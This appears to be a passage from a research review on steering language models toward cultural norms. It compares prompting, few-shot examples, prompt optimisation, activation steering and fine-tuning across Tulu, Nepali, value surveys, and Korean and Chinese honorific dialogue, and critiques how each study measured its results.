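Devadiga and Chopra built the prompt in stages, then removed one layer at a time from the finished version. Each cell below gives grammatical accuracy, then contamination, both in per cent.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 25 / 75 | 20 / 80 | 15 / 82 |
| With grammar | 63 / 28 | 62 / 32 | 58 / 35 |
| With grammar and prohibitions | 72 / 10 | 70 / 12 | 65 / 15 |
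| Full prompt | 85 / 5 | 82 / 7 | 78 / 6 |
| Full prompt without prohibitions | 78 / 18 | 72 / 23 | 70 / 21 |
| Full prompt without grammar | 60 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 70 / 10 |
| Full prompt without examples | 82 / 6 | 80 / 8 | 76 / 7 |
| Full prompt without checklist | 83 / 9 | 80 / 11 | 76 / 10 |

Adding grammar to the bare instruction made the biggest difference, raising accuracy by 38 to 43 points and more than halving contamination. The prohibitions then cut contamination by another 18 to 20 points. They probably work because "never use *naanu*, use *yān*" gives the model both the likely mistake and its replacement, whereas with "answer in Tulu" the model has to find the replacement itself.

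Devadiga and Chopra conclude that the value of grammar depends on the model, because removing it lowered accuracy by about 25 points for Gemini and GPT-4o but only 8 for Llama. But Llama gained the most when they first added it. Its smaller drop is more likely explained by Llama being able to recover much of the same information from the other layers.

In a further test, the researchers gave Gemini deliberately wrong grammar, with swapped case endings and incorrect verb tables. Its accuracy fell to 38 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when it had no grammar, so the model was clearly using the grammar it was given.

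The row without examples matters most for prompt-only steering, because that version contains only instructions. Its accuracy was just two or three points lower than the full prompt's, a difference of two or three answers in a test of 100 questions, but the native speakers found its answers less natural. Examples alone did much worse. With 20 examples and no rules, Gemini reached 58 per cent accuracy and 32 per cent contamination.

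The checklist seems to have helped less than the study's account of the prompt's development suggests. Accuracy rose from 67 to 85 per cent in the version that introduced it, but that version also added the examples and fuller grammar tables. Removing the checklist from the finished prompt lowered each model's accuracy by 2 points and raised contamination by 4.

Other research found less benefit from grammar explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the explanations in a grammar book of Kalamang, a small language that models had not seen in training, from the book's translated example sentences. Adding the explanations to the examples raised scores by only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English. Removing the examples lowered scores by up to 8 points. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual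 Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings for Manchu, where dictionaries helped more than grammar.

The results may be compatible. The Tulu grammar layer consists largely of tables of actual word forms, so it works partly as a dictionary, unlike a prose explanation of case endings. The Tulu test also scored grammar directly, whereas a translation score depends heavily on vocabulary.

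### How much the scores prove

Both automatic scores are biased in favour of the prompt. The contamination score counts only replies that contain any of the 50 Kannada words the prompt prohibits, so it would miss a reply full of other Kannada words. The grammar checker uses the same rules as the prompt, although it agreed fairly well with human judgements on a separate set of answers.

Three native speakers rated 150 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With the full prompt instead of the bare instruction, scores rose from 1.7 to 4.4 for vocabulary, from 2.1 to 4.3 for grammar and from 2.0 to 3.6 for fluency. The same speakers had helped with the grammar, so they may have preferred the variety of Tulu they had described, but that is unlikely to explain gains of more than two points in vocabulary and grammar. They still found that the answers sounded translated.

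The prompt contains far fewer words than a conversation needs, and the source of the rest of the models' Tulu is less clear. The test questions may have required little vocabulary beyond the prompt's, or the models may have already learned more Tulu than they normally use. Testing them on subjects the prompt doesn't cover, such as car repairs or a hospital visit, would help to distinguish these explanations.

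### Correct Tulu and polite Tulu

The study mainly measured whether the models wrote correct Tulu. One of the six human ratings, for register, covered politeness, and it rose from 2.2 to 3.9. The raters agreed less about register than about grammar. Some of the gain may come from the models replying in Tulu instead of Kannada, since a reply in Kannada can hardly have the right Tulu register. In a separate analysis of errors in 200 replies, register mismatches were the most common type, at 25 per cent of the total.

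A model has to produce Tulu before it can be polite in Tulu, because the respectful pronouns and verb endings are part of the language. But correct Tulu can still be rude. A sentence that addresses a grandmother with the familiar "you" would pass both automatic tests if its grammar were correct and it contained no Kannada words. To find such mistakes, researchers would have to tell the model who the listener is and check which form it used, as in the Javanese conversation test.

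One line of the prompt, an instruction to replace Kannada *nīnu* with Tulu *Ir*, could even cause mistakes of this kind. Both words mean "you", but *nīnu* is familiar and *Ir* is respectful, so a model that always followed the instruction would use the respectful form even with a toddler. The grammar layer distinguishes formal from informal pronouns, but the prompt would also need to specify whom to address with each.

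### Choosing examples in Nepali

Examples helped more than written rules in studies of Nepali, though on a very different task. *Prompt Engineering for Nepali NER* (Yadav, Suravee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on named-entity recognition, which means marking the words that name people, places or organisations. The model, released in December 2024, officially supports Hindi, a close relative of Nepali. It had to label every word of 493 sentences in a strict machine-readable format.

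Without examples, the model often failed to produce a usable answer in three attempts. The table compares four ways of organising the task.

| Prompting technique | No usable answer, zero-shot | No usable answer, one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64% | 2% |
| Reason step by step | 64% | 22% |
| Draft, criticise and repair | 73% | 8% |
| Find the names, then their types, then label each word | 55% | 1% |

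Yadav and colleagues describe both the zero-shot and the one-shot prompts as unreliable and exclude them from their accuracy scores, partly because the model invented words that were not in the sentence. But in their counts, one example already prevented most of the unusable answers. Much of the zero-shot failure was therefore a matter of format, and an example in Hindi might have helped almost as much.

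With ten Nepali examples, the best technique reached an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names the model found, and a perfect score is 1. Adding more examples, up to 75, did not improve the score.

The choice of examples mattered too. Yadav and colleagues picked sentences that contained many names and, between them, every type of label. On a sample of 25 test sentences, prompts with five chosen examples scored 0.71, the same as prompts with 50 random ones, and prompts with 25 chosen examples scored 0.83. The 50 random sentences contained more than twice as many labelled name words as the five chosen ones, so the number of names doesn't fully explain the result. But the random sentences had very few place names of more than one word, so they gave the model little guidance on labelling those. With only 25 test sentences, the exact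 gaps are uncertain.

Two other studies found that examples help. *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali* (Neupane, Chapagain and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's score on Nepali news rose from 0.31 with no examples to 0.55 with ten random ones and 0.64 with ten that resembled the test sentence. GPT-4o's output was consistent enough to score even without examples, so the examples did more than fix its format.

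The newest test, from November, used Gemma 4 26B on 214 Nepali tweets that were difficult for a smaller trained model. *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (Wang, 2026) reports few formatting errors, although software also enforced the format. The F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 57.9 without examples. It was 58.2 when written definitions of the name types were added, and 67.3 when 40 similar examples were added instead.

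Definitions probably did little because Gemma had already learned what a person or a place is. The examples showed how the annotators had applied those categories to messy tweets. For Tulu, the written material contained words and forms that the models lacked or rarely used. Whether instructions or examples work better may therefore depend mostly on which contains the information the model lacks.

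All this is only indirect evidence about social norms. In the labelling task, the model copies and tags Nepali words without having to write its own sentences or consider a listener. *Linguistic Taboos and Euphemisms in Nepali* (2020) describes how speakers can add the honorifics *jee* or *jyu* to a name for politeness, and often use a kinship term instead of a name. A model could label every such name correctly without knowing when to add *jyu*. The method of choosing examples might still work for social norms. A developer could pick replies that cover every speech level and several kinds of relationship, whereas a random set might contain only polite replies to strangers.

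### What a long prompt costs

Writing the Tulu prompt takes much less work than collecting enough text to train a model, but far more than adding a line about the reader. Native speakers had to explain the grammar and validated 200 sample questions and answers. Most of this work would have to be redone for another language. The rules mainly follow the Tulu of Mangalore. Most Tulu speakers don't write in the romanised form the prompt uses, but the romanisation is consistent, so software could convert the replies into Kannada script. The model has to process the prompt's 2,800 tokens with every question, but this is minor compared with the experts' time.

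Training did about as well as prompting in Tulu. Devadiga and Chopra mention a small model, fine-tuned on a limited Tulu dataset, that reached 76 per cent accuracy with 8 per cent contamination, slightly worse than the full prompt, but they give few details and don't treat this as a strict comparison. Training has a clear advantage in Nepali, where researchers have thousands of labelled sentences. Fine-tuned models exceed 0.97 on the dataset where Yadav and colleagues reached 0.84 with prompts. In Wang's newer test, a small trained model also beat Gemma 4 on the full set of tweets, by 80.8 to 74.1.

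Training can also make a model better at using a detailed prompt. Šnajdr and colleagues gave small models prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, and rewarded them for good translations. On five languages not used in this training, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material lowered it to 0.09. The same prompt may therefore work better with a model that has been trained to use such prompts.

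The Tulu method suggests a better test for Javanese, where the written guide explained when to use each speech level but not which words belong to it. A prompt could add pairs such as "when a grandmother is eating, never write *mangan*, write *dhahar*". Much of the expert work is already done, because existing dictionaries sort words by level. Nobody appears to have tried such a list in a prompt.

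## Value surveys: asking a model to answer as someone from a given country

The Tulu prompt was several pages long, but a larger body of research steers models with one sentence, such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." Researchers call this cultural prompting. They ask the model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in that country. The questions are mostly about values, such as the importance of religion or of being consulted by one's boss, and the model usually answers with a number.

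*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of this kind, found that five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming another country in the prompt brought their answers closer to that country's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) summarizes later work as showing that naming a country moves the answers part of the way towards that country's, but that they still lean towards dominant cultures.

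### Measuring the distance to a country

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a survey developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions produce six indices, each calculated from four answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Power distance, which concerns how far people accept unequal power, is

35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + a constant.

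Q7 and Q2 are the average answers on how important it is to be consulted by one's boss and to have a boss one can respect, respectively. The other two questions also concern authority. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on the six indices. The table shows this calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and Japan, using rounded figures.

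| Index | Japan | Llama, no country named | Gap | Llama, told it is Japanese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | 67 | 13 | 102 | 48 |
| Individualism | 46 | 42 | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| Masculinity | 95 | 33 | 62 | 33 | 62 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 62 | 30 | 87 | 5 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | 57 | 31 | 72 | 16 |
| Indulgence | 42 | 38 | 4 | 3 | 39 |
| *Distance* | | | *144* | | *174* |

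The prompt moved Llama closer to Japan on two indices and further away on two others, but the total distance rose. The power distance index went up by 35 points, which is the same amount it would move if the answer to a single question changed by one point. Without that increase, the total distance would have fallen to 139 and the prompt would have counted as a success.

### Two models, six countries

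Luther and Brown asked every question 50 times for each model and country. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance to the six countries for seven of the eight models. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1, which ended up close to several countries, and Llama 3.1, the only model whose total distance did not fall.

| Country | DeepSeek-V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | Llama 3.1, no country named | Llama 3.1, prompted |
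|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 98 | 181 | 131 |
| Japan | 252 | 98 | 144 | 174 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 | 68 | 136 |
| India | 168 | 81 | 79 | 162 |
| France | 153 | 209 | 82 | 189 |
| China | 258 | 180 | 145 | 170 |
| *Total* | *1,037* | *792* | *699* | *962* |

DeepSeek's total fell by 24 per cent and Llama's rose by 38 per cent. (Luther and Brown give 31 and 27 per cent, because they divide by the total after prompting.) Llama moved away from the target in five of six cases, but it had started with the lowest total of all eight models. Its default answers were already close to those of Iran, India and France, so any large change was more likely to move them further away. Even after prompting, its total was slightly lower than GPT-5's.

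France was the hardest country to steer the models towards. When told they were French, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French.

### Ten models in eleven languages

Luther and Brown wrote all their prompts in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared the effect of naming a culture with that of asking in the local language. The study put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages, paired with 11 countries. The questions came from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, a long-running project on beliefs and norms around the world. According to the 2025 preprint, the study collected 332,640 answers between November 2024 and April 2025, from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

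They did not calculate distances on Hofstede's indices, because the constants behind the real countries' scores are unpublished. The missing constants are a serious problem for Luther and Brown's totals. Their constants put the midpoint of the models' own scores at 50, so every distance depends on which models they included. Leaving out Llama's answers for France would have shifted every other indulgence score by about ten points.

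Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used correlations instead, which measure whether a model's scores rise and fall from country to country as people's do. Across Hofstede's six indices, the correlation averaged 0.10 for prompts that were only translated into the local language and 0.28 for local-language prompts that also named the culture. English prompts that named the culture did at least as well, reaching 0.78 on individualism, compared with 0.59 for local-language prompts that named it. With only 11 countries, a single correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance, but the methods ranked in the same order on most indices.

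A model can rank countries correctly and still give answers for all of them that are too close to its default. When people were asked whether abortion is justifiable, the standard deviation of the country averages was 45 per cent of the mean. For the models, it was 7 per cent when only the language changed and 18 per cent when an English prompt named the culture. Overall, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of where the model was developed.

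Japan's place in that group seems to contradict Luther and Brown, who found it among the countries furthest from the models' defaults. The results probably differ because they come from different surveys. Japanese respondents answer the World Values Survey questions much as Germans do, but Japan has extreme scores on several indices in Hofstede's survey. How close a model appears to be to Japanese values therefore depends heavily on which values a researcher asks about.

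Some of the models also added national stereotypes to their answers. When answering as a Russian, Llama 3.1 sometimes began with "Comrade". When answering as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields as the ideal job.

### Playing a person and predicting one

A test of newer models suggests that the wording of the request matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries, and measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt named no country, the gaps averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, and a negative number means the gap grew.

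| Model | Local language only | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did better when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer than when asked to role-play that person. For GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap, while role-play closed about a tenth.

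The remaining gap overstates how wrong the models were. No model could have closed it completely, because each gave a single answer to questions that people in the same country answer differently. If 62 per cent of a country's respondents choose one of several unordered options, a model that picks the same option still has a gap of 0.38.

The improvement was largest on questions about religion and for countries, such as Jordan and Egypt, whose answers differ most from the models' default answers. It was small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. Questions about trust in institutions stayed difficult. The models seem to reproduce broad contrasts between countries better than finer ones.

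### Letting software write the prompt

A person wrote each of these prompts. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, had software search for better ones. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. They measured how far the model was from a country by the straight-line distance between their points on the map.

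In each round of the search, one model proposes new wordings of the instruction, the target model answers the ten questions with each, and the software favours wordings that bring its answers closer to the real countries. Depending on its settings, the best optimiser can also add worked examples, so it may go beyond instructions. Eren and colleagues ran the search on 80 per cent of the countries and tested the result on the other 20 per cent, rotating the groups.

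The handwritten baseline prompt, "You are a citizen of X", reduced the average distance for all five open models tested. For Llama 4, the distance was 2.82 with no country, 2.01 with the handwritten prompt and 0.82 with the best optimised prompt. Optimised prompts also gave lower distances than the handwritten one for Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models, by between 0.3 and 0.5. For Llama 3.3, the distance was slightly higher with the best optimised prompt (1.02) than with the handwritten one (0.97).

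The results depended heavily on which model proposed the wordings. When Llama 3.2 1B proposed them, the same optimiser produced prompts that were worse than the handwritten line for three of the five models. The gains also varied by country. For GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt reduced the distance to Jordanian answers by 4.29 but the distance to American answers by only 0.14, because the model's default answers were already fairly close to American ones.

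Tests on new countries show that the prompts didn't just encode the answers of the countries used in the search. But the search and the tests used the same ten questions, so a prompt could have improved the model's answers to those questions without affecting anything else it writes. The method could also be used outside surveys. For example, a developer could use it to improve a prompt for Korean speech levels, with LoCar's check of verb endings as part of the score.

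### Training and steering

Three studies from 2026 went beyond written instructions. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models for particular tasks, such as detecting offensive language in Arabic or spam in Turkish. Its system, CultureManager, uses GPT-4o to write search queries about a culture and turn the web results into labelled examples in the task's format. It then trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each culture. The model classifies each new text by culture and applies the matching adapter.

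The table gives average F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks per language. The prompt was a role-play instruction based on anthropological methods.

| Language | No steering | Prompt | Trained on survey answers | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
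| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 61.7 |

CultureManager beat the prompt in every language, though by less than a point in Arabic. Training on answers to the World Values Survey did no better than the prompt in any language, and in Chinese it made the model worse. Adding machine-written variations of the survey questions helped in four languages, but less than CultureManager did. Chinese answers to survey questions about family or religion apparently do little to help a model recognise Chinese spam.

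A larger model didn't make prompting reliable. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt came within half a point of CultureManager in Arabic. But in Bengali, the prompt lowered the score from 33.0 to 18.2, while CultureManager raised it to 50.7.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal activity as it wrote, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable topics such as Indian cuisine. They identified the components that best distinguished 22 countries, then strengthened those typical of the target country during creative writing.

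Two LLM judges compared the steered text with text produced by a prompt that said "I am from" the country. On Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, they judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons and the prompted text in 24 per cent; the rest were ties. Steering and prompting together won 55 per cent of comparisons against the prompt alone. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone lost to the prompt, but the combination beat it.

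This suggests that the model contained more information about many of these countries than the prompt elicited. However, "I am from X" is a weak baseline, because it shifted answers less than the other two ways of naming a country in Wedgwood and colleagues' test. Khanuja and colleagues also chose each country's steering strength by searching for one that outscored the prompt, which biases the comparison in favour of steering.

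Methods that bring a model closer to a country's answers can also make its answers more uniform. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as respondents described by country, sex, education and other details. Agreement with the real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

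The diversity score measures how much answers differ between people from different countries, real or simulated. Real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and all scored below 11 afterwards. The models gave 2.1 to 2.7 different answers per question before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards, compared with 3.6 for people. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models chose "not very much" every time, whereas 54 per cent of real respondents chose "somewhat".

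The diversity score compares countries with one another, so it doesn't directly measure differences within a culture. But a model that gives almost everyone the same answer can't preserve those differences. Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested only fine-tuning, and it is not known whether optimised prompts have the same effect. An average distance like the one Eren and colleagues minimised would not reveal this effect, because it compares one point for the model with one point for the country.

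### From a survey answer to a sentence

None of the survey tests measures whether a model would speak correctly to an elder. The model replies with a number or picks an option, so it never has to address a listener or choose a verb ending. Even a perfect score would show only what the model knows about a population, not what it can produce in conversation.

The prompt also leaves out the relationship between speaker and addressee, which matters most for choosing an honorific. "You are from India" doesn't specify whether the model is addressing a grandmother or a toddler, and it doesn't distinguish Hindi from Bengali or Tulu. Speakers of these languages change forms several times a day without changing their values. In the Japanese email study, the useful prompt specified that a subordinate was writing to a supervisor.

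People's attitudes to rank can also differ from the language they use to mark it. A Japanese employee who dislikes hierarchy still writes *desu* and *masu* to a supervisor. When Luther and Brown told GPT-5 to answer as a Japanese person, it scored 84 on power distance, far above Japan's 54. The model evidently associated Japan with hierarchy, and even exaggerated how hierarchical it is, but the score doesn't show whether it would use the humble *mairimasu* for its own actions and avoid it for a guest's.

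Sijan and colleagues found that most models erred towards too much politeness in Bengali. This suggests that a Western default in values doesn't lead directly to Western manners, which would make models too familiar with Bengali speakers. A prompt that moved an overly polite model towards greater respect for authority might bring its survey answers closer to Bangladesh's but make its choice of pronouns worse.

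Eren and colleagues caution that a smaller distance on the map does not necessarily mean a model will behave appropriately in open-ended writing or dialogue. Researchers could check this directly by giving several models the same country prompt, then having each one answer a value survey and talk with listeners of different rank. If the models with the best survey scores also chose the best forms of address, surveys could serve as an inexpensive first test.

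## Korean and Chinese: revising drafts with an expert example

Answers to value surveys can also go into the prompt. Hong and colleagues gave a language model South Korean responses to the World Values Survey and asked it for norms of Korean conversation. One norm it produced was that an apology to a superior should be immediate and without excuses. The researchers used norms like this to build NormGenesis, a collection of 10,800 invented conversations in Korean, Chinese and English for training chatbots.

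The Korean and Chinese drafts often sounded wrong, so the researchers had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, revise them with an expert's corrected example in the prompt. They present the faults in the drafts as evidence that prompt-only methods are brittle in languages with elaborate systems of respect. The revised drafts scored much higher. But the study didn't test revision without the example, or including the example in the prompt for the first draft, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the example, the revision step or both.

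### From a norm to a conversation

NormGenesis covers 12 kinds of social act, including apologies, condolences, requests and replies to compliments. The work had four stages:

1. A model wrote ten norms for each kind of act in each language, 360 in all, and native speakers or cultural experts checked them.
2. For each norm, a model wrote short scenarios and expanded each one into a situation of three to five sentences, which set out the speakers' relationship, feelings and tone.
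3. GPT-4.1 revised the scenarios and situations, guided by the expert's example.
4. GPT-4.1 turned each situation into a conversation, and a model labelled every turn by whether it followed the norm and what it did, such as apologise or criticise.

In a third of the conversations the speakers follow the norm, in a third they break it, and in a third they break it and then repair the damage.

The prompt asked for Chinese and English norms that matched the Korean ones in meaning and function. This led to some odd results, such as an American norm for apologies that people needn't bow to their elders, which few Americans would think to mention. The method could also miss Chinese norms that have no Korean counterpart.

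The drafting prompts in the second stage contained the norm, an instruction to use names and honorifics common in the country and, for some norms, a sample phrase. This gave the model more guidance than the "static" prompts from earlier work that Hong and colleagues criticise. However, the published templates contain no rule about which speech level to use with whom.

### One correction and nine drafts

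The model wrote ten scenarios for each norm and type of conversation, and an expert corrected one of the ten. The revision prompt contained the original and corrected versions, with instructions for GPT-4.1 to rewrite the other nine in the expert's style, without shortening them or repeating itself, and to cover a wide range of settings and relationships.

Showing a model a draft with an expert's correction has an advantage over showing it an ordinary example, because the model can infer what the expert thought was wrong.

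The expert's work was substantial. At one correction for every nine drafts, the expert would have written 360 corrections per language, or 120 if the three types of conversation shared an example. According to the paper's main text, the system retrieves examples that resemble the draft in intent, emotion and structure, but according to the appendix, it uses one example per norm. If the appendix is right, the method is closer to an ordinary one-shot prompt than Hong and colleagues suggest when they contrast it with few-shot prompting.

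The stopping rule also has two descriptions. In one, the model sees the original, the revision and a quality score, and decides whether to revise again. In the other, revision continues until the score passes a threshold. The difference matters little because drafts went through 1.2 rounds on average. If every draft had at least one round, at most one in five had a second, so the results mostly reflect a single revision.

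### An apology that changes level halfway

In the paper's clearest example of a register error, Minsu arrives late at a café where his friends are waiting. He begins *Yaedeura, jeongmal mianhaeyo* ("Guys, I'm really sorry"), with a haeyo ending. He then switches to casual hae forms to explain that he got the time wrong (*chakgakhaesseo*) and ask whether he kept them waiting (*gidarige haetji?*). Close friends would expect the casual *mianhae* in the first sentence too. A Korean speaker might use *mianhaeyo* as a joke, but nothing in the scene suggests one.

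The other Korean example has a different fault, which is repetition. Taehun tells his father that he failed a job interview, and the narrator has him lower his head and speak three times in a few lines. He does, however, speak to his father politely throughout.

One of the three Chinese examples is also about repetition, with a son telling his mother that he is "really really very very" sorry. In another, an employee calls a director "brother Lin" and switches between *nín*, the respectful "you", and the familiar *nǐ* in one short speech. In the third, a student apologises to a teacher in stiff literary Chinese and then lapses into a chatty *bù hǎoyìsi ha* ("oops, sorry").

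These errors are real, and three of the five concern register. But the researchers chose the examples to illustrate common problems and did not count how often each occurred. They also compared drafts with revisions by native speakers and listed the recurring faults, such as formulaic phrases, too few kinds of gesture, and weak signals of rank. A table showing how many drafts had each fault before and after revision would have been much stronger evidence of brittleness.

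The paper also contrasts a good Korean apology from NormGenesis with a bad one that represents the method behind NormDial, an earlier dataset of English and Chinese dialogues. The two apologies come from different conversations, so the comparison shows that a prompt can produce a bad Korean apology, but not that revision would have fixed it.

### Before and after scores

GPT-4o and human raters scored the drafts and revisions from 1 to 5. The table gives their combined averages.

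| Criterion | Korean draft | Korean revision | Chinese draft | Chinese revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 3.59 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 4.93 |
| Norm alignment | 4.58 | 4.91 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Faithfulness to the draft | – | 4.77 | – | 4.87 |

Language quality rose by 1.32 points in both languages. Norm alignment rose by only 0.33 in Korean and 0.14 in Chinese, but the drafts were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve. Taken at face value, these scores are evidence against the claim that prompting fails at social norms. The model was given instructions about the norm and, by the study's measure, nearly always wrote something that fitted it.

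The norm score may not measure good behaviour, though. The scoring prompt defined 1 as completely unrelated to the norm and 5 as perfectly aligned with it. A third of the scenarios in NormGenesis show people breaking a norm on purpose, yet the revised Chinese texts averaged 4.995. Either the raters did not score those scenarios, or they gave high marks to any text that was about the right norm.

The same prompt told raters to ignore grammar and style, so a wrong verb ending, if it affected any score, would have lowered the language score. Clumsy phrasing and ordinary mistakes would have lowered that score too. Some of the 1.32-point gain in Korean may come from corrected honorifics, but the scores don't show how much.

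In one published example, the revision is better written, but the draft had few honorific problems to fix. Minsu, now an office worker, presents the wrong figures at a meeting and apologises to the company president with *joesonghamnida*, in the hapsyo level, which was already polite enough. The revision keeps this and adds detail, such as Minsu being briefly lost for words and the room growing calm again. It also moves the president's reply from hae to haeyo and has the narrator honour the president, with *malsseumhasyeotda* ("said") where the draft had the plain *daedaphaetda* ("answered"). The draft's choices were also acceptable, since a president could use either level with an employee and Korean narrators often don't honour their characters.

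The Chinese examples are harder to interpret because the paper prints the draft scenarios in broken English. In one, an employee who is late says "I don't have excuse". The revised version is in fluent English with some Chinese phrases, including the word for a bow in the middle of an English sentence. GPT-4.1 doesn't normally write broken English, so the drafts may be rough translations of Chinese originals. If raters saw the texts as printed, the gain in language quality has little to do with Chinese.

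### How reliable the ratings are

The scoring prompts presented the two versions together, labelled "Initial Text" and "Refined Text". These labels indicate which version should be better, and a language model can pick up on that. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order would have taken almost no effort.

The human raters were six graduate students from outside the research team, four Korean and two Chinese. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.81 in Korean and 0.72 in Chinese. Hong and colleagues report that raters saw a random sample of 100 dialogues per type. Yet all 36 of the human averages published for the finished conversations are multiples of one eighth. Averages of eight ratings would fit this pattern, but averages over 100 dialogues would almost never all do so. The human averages may therefore be based on far fewer ratings than the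 reported sample implies.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. As precautions, they gave raters detailed scoring guides, used native speakers, and had several experts review the material so that the example would not reflect only one person's taste. They also report that GPT-4o's scores for the conversations correlated with the human scores at 0.93 in Korean and 0.95 in Chinese.

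That correlation is less reassuring than it looks because it includes the conversations in which speakers are rude on purpose, and any judge that marks those down will largely agree with people. Without them, the correlation across the remaining 12 Korean averages is only about 0.4. Jeong and colleagues also found that LLM judges have trouble telling Korean speech levels apart, so a judge like GPT-4o could have missed some register errors in both drafts and revisions.

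Biased scoring is still unlikely to explain the whole gain in language quality, which is about a third of the scale. The revisions probably do read better, but the explanation for why they do is weak.

### The pilot in Malay and Urdu

The researchers repeated the revision step in two more languages, with these average scores:

| Language | Draft, GPT-4o | Revision, GPT-4o | Draft, people | Revision, people |
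|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.62 | 4.83 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Urdu | 3.22 | 4.78 | 3.17 | 4.22 |

People also preferred the revisions in both languages, so the effect is less likely to be specific to Korean and Chinese. GPT-4o rated the Malay drafts almost one point higher than people did.

The pilot seems to have been very small, since the human averages match what three ratings per criterion would produce. The averages also combine the criteria, so they don't show whether the revisions followed social norms better or only improved the language. Urdu would be a good language for testing this because it has the same three respectful and familiar words for "you" as Hindi, and researchers could count how often each version used the right one.

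### Models trained on the conversations

Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the finished conversations and compared their replies with those of other models. In blind tests, native Korean speakers preferred the trained GPT-4o mini to the untrained one by 68 per cent to 32. In Chinese, 77 per cent of choices went to the model trained on NormGenesis, 18 per cent to one trained on NormDial and 5 per cent to the untrained model. In automatic comparisons across several models, those trained on NormGenesis beat those trained on NormDial in 51 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language.

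The data are clearly useful for training. But in these tests the model was prompted only to continue a conversation naturally and coherently for five more turns, with no mention of a norm or the speakers' relationship. The untrained model therefore had almost no steering, and its weaker result doesn't show how well it would have done with good instructions. The paper also identifies the test conversations used for English and Chinese, but not for Korean.

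The researchers did not train a second model on conversations made from the unrevised drafts, so it is unclear whether the revision step contributed to these results. The preference could instead come from the norms, the variety of scenarios or GPT-4.1's dialogue writing.

In a further test, on conversations in which someone has already behaved badly, raters preferred a model trained on NormGenesis to one trained on NormDial in 82 per cent of cases. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the training conversations that show people repairing an offence. However, the training set also contained the other two types of conversation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of repairs. The researchers also mention that some raters liked the untrained model's short, direct replies when the situation called for a quick apology.

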